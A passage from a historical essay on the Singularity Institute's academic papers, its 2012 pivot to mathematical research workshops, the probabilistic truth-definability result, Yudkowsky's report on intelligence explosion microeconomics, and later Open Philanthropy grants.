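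In a comment on Karnofsky's critique, another commenter said the papers had seemed "fluffy" to him because they argued for things he considered obvious, such as a good chance of human-level AI before 2100. He had come to see them as outreach more than research. He still thought them worthwhile, because journalists and conference organisers turn to people with publications when they need an expert. This benefit is plausible, but he gave no example of anyone being invited or consulted for this reason.

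Peer review also didn't guarantee that a paper was correct. In December 2012 the institute promoted Armstrong and Sotala's conference paper, which used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them about when it would arrive. They reported that people in every decade tended to predict AI in 15 to 25 years, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. The referees had missed an error in the dataset, and a note now beside the announcement in the institute's newsletter warns that the findings rest on it.

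In all these exchanges, nobody said that one of the institute's new papers had changed their mind about it. The closest case is the LessWrong reader who felt calmer after seeing a draft of "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", but that reader already sympathised with the institute. People rarely announce such changes in public, and an academic who quietly stopped regarding the institute as a group of cranks would have left no record. The institute clearly sought credibility through its papers, but there is much less evidence that it gained any.

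### The pivot to research

In December 2012, Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute was making its biggest shift since it founded the Summit in 2006, which he summed up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He said the institute had spent twelve years mainly on building a movement, and that the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could pay them.

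The institute had handed over or was handing over two of its main activities. Singularity University, a separate organisation that teaches courses on new technologies, had bought the Singularity Summit, and the new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the classes on reasoning. The similar names were confusing, so the institute agreed to change its own as part of the sale. It put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team and could not use that money for running costs. Donors had also offered to match new gifts up to a total of $115,000.

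These changes addressed one of Karnofsky's complaints. He had written in May that the staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, and little on AI or the theory of making it friendly. But his critique can't be the whole explanation, because Shulman had said in late 2011 that Yudkowsky planned to return to AI full time after finishing his book, and that the institute had already attracted several talented mathematicians and computer scientists but had no research programme for them to join.

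Muehlhauser cited the institute's 30-odd papers as proof that it hadn't neglected research, and he didn't present the change of course as a retreat from academic writing. His description of the papers was generous, since in June he had defended them mainly on other grounds. Under the new plan, small groups of mathematicians would meet for about a week at a time to do a different kind of research.

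The first of these workshops had just taken place in Berkeley, from 11 to 17 November. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz worked on one problem, partly to find out how large a team should be and whether such problems were tractable. They thought their result was worth one to three papers, and later circulated it as a draft called "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic".

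The problem goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of "this sentence is false". This matters for a machine that designs its own successor, because it has to reason about a system much like itself. The four tried to get around Tarski's result by assigning probabilities to sentences.

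The paradox seems at first to return. Let *G* be the sentence "the probability of *G* is less than ½", and suppose that the system has exact access to its own probabilities.

- If it gives *G* less than ½, it knows that *G* is true and should give it 1.
- If it gives *G* ½ or more, it knows that *G* is false and should give it 0.

Either way, the system contradicts itself. The four avoided this by letting the system determine its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. It can then give *G* a probability of ½ and assign probability 1 to the claim that this figure lies within a millionth of ½, or a billionth, but it cannot determine whether the figure is just below ½. They proved that a consistent set of probabilities like this exists.

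The result is far from a safe machine. But it is a proof, so work like it was more likely than the chapters in the Springer book to impress outsiders who doubted the institute.

By October 2013 the new strategy was well under way, judging by Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a meeting between Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Christiano was still developing the result from the workshop. Muehlhauser and his colleagues were organising more workshops, contacting technical people who might attend, and running small pilot projects to see what worked in outreach and research. Yudkowsky's next job was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and he was considering posting the first draft on Facebook.

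### A report without a journal

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky examined how much a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, the question Muehlhauser and Salamon had left open. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky began with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew, doubling about every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, knew this and could stop the reaction safely. Yudkowsky argued that nobody understood intelligence as well as Fermi understood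 uranium. He wasn't claiming that the two processes were alike, but the example does show that the speed of an explosion depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it yields. A machine that improves by rewriting its software can go through many rounds while another waits for a new chip factory.

He then set out three positions on what the factor might be for intelligence:

| Return on reinvestment | What would happen | Evidence its supporters might offer |
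|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A "fizzle", with improvements soon running out | A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating |
| Slightly above 1 | "Combustion", with the whole economy gradually speeding up | World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades |
| Well above 1 | An explosion, perhaps led by a single machine | Later stages of human evolution did not take exponentially longer than earlier ones |

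In the fizzle, work *w* improves the machine only by log(*w*). A million units of work yields a gain of about 13.8 units, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting those 13.8 units along with the original million achieves almost nothing, because it raises the gain by only about 0.00001.

Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion hypothesis but didn't claim to have proved it. He wanted people on every side to state their assumptions as return curves and then say which curves the historical record ruled out. People who disagreed about the future could then check whether they also disagreed about past events, such as the growth of the human brain. This method was more useful for settling the argument than anything in the institute's earlier review chapter.

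Yudkowsky also dismissed some definitions that make the problem look easier than it is, such as Bringsjord's, which counted a machine as improving itself only if it could move into a more powerful computational class. Yudkowsky replied that a program might rewrite itself for a week and come back with powerful new technology without meeting that condition. For his own purposes, he was content to describe intelligence as "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains".

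The institute issued this as its own technical report, the first of 2013. It runs to almost 90 pages before the references, several times the length of a normal journal article, and a referee would surely have objected to phrases like "smartish stuff". Yudkowsky also ended with an open problem and a discussion of what it would take for the institute to fund more work on it, which is closer to a call for collaborators than to finished research. He was still revising the text that September, which he couldn't have done with a printed article. These are probably the main reasons he didn't send it to a journal, along with his old doubts about writing for philosophers.

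Publishing it this way doesn't seem to have hurt him much, since Thorstad cited it years later but not the institute's peer-reviewed papers. A critic of the singularity hypothesis had to respond to it because it addressed the main weakness in the argument.

### What came of the academic effort

Papers already under way kept appearing until 2014, but new explanatory work was more likely to go straight online. For instance, Muehlhauser and Williamson posted a discussion on LessWrong of ideal advisor theories, the family that includes coherent extrapolated volition. The institute still used academic venues. In 2015 its researchers presented a paper on machines that accept correction at a workshop of AAAI, one of the large AI conferences where it had published nothing before 2014.

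Muehlhauser's "mission accomplished" referred to all the institute's work to build support, including the Summit and LessWrong, and he cited the size of the community as proof. He counted the papers but didn't say what they had achieved. The institute's leaders came no closer than this to publicly judging the academic effort in these years.

Karnofsky eventually changed his mind about the cause, and by 2016 risks from advanced AI were a priority for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of GiveWell. The foundation gave the institute $500,000 that year despite serious doubts about its technical research. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of the institute's work on logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet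 proved. The institute had posted that work online itself in 2016.
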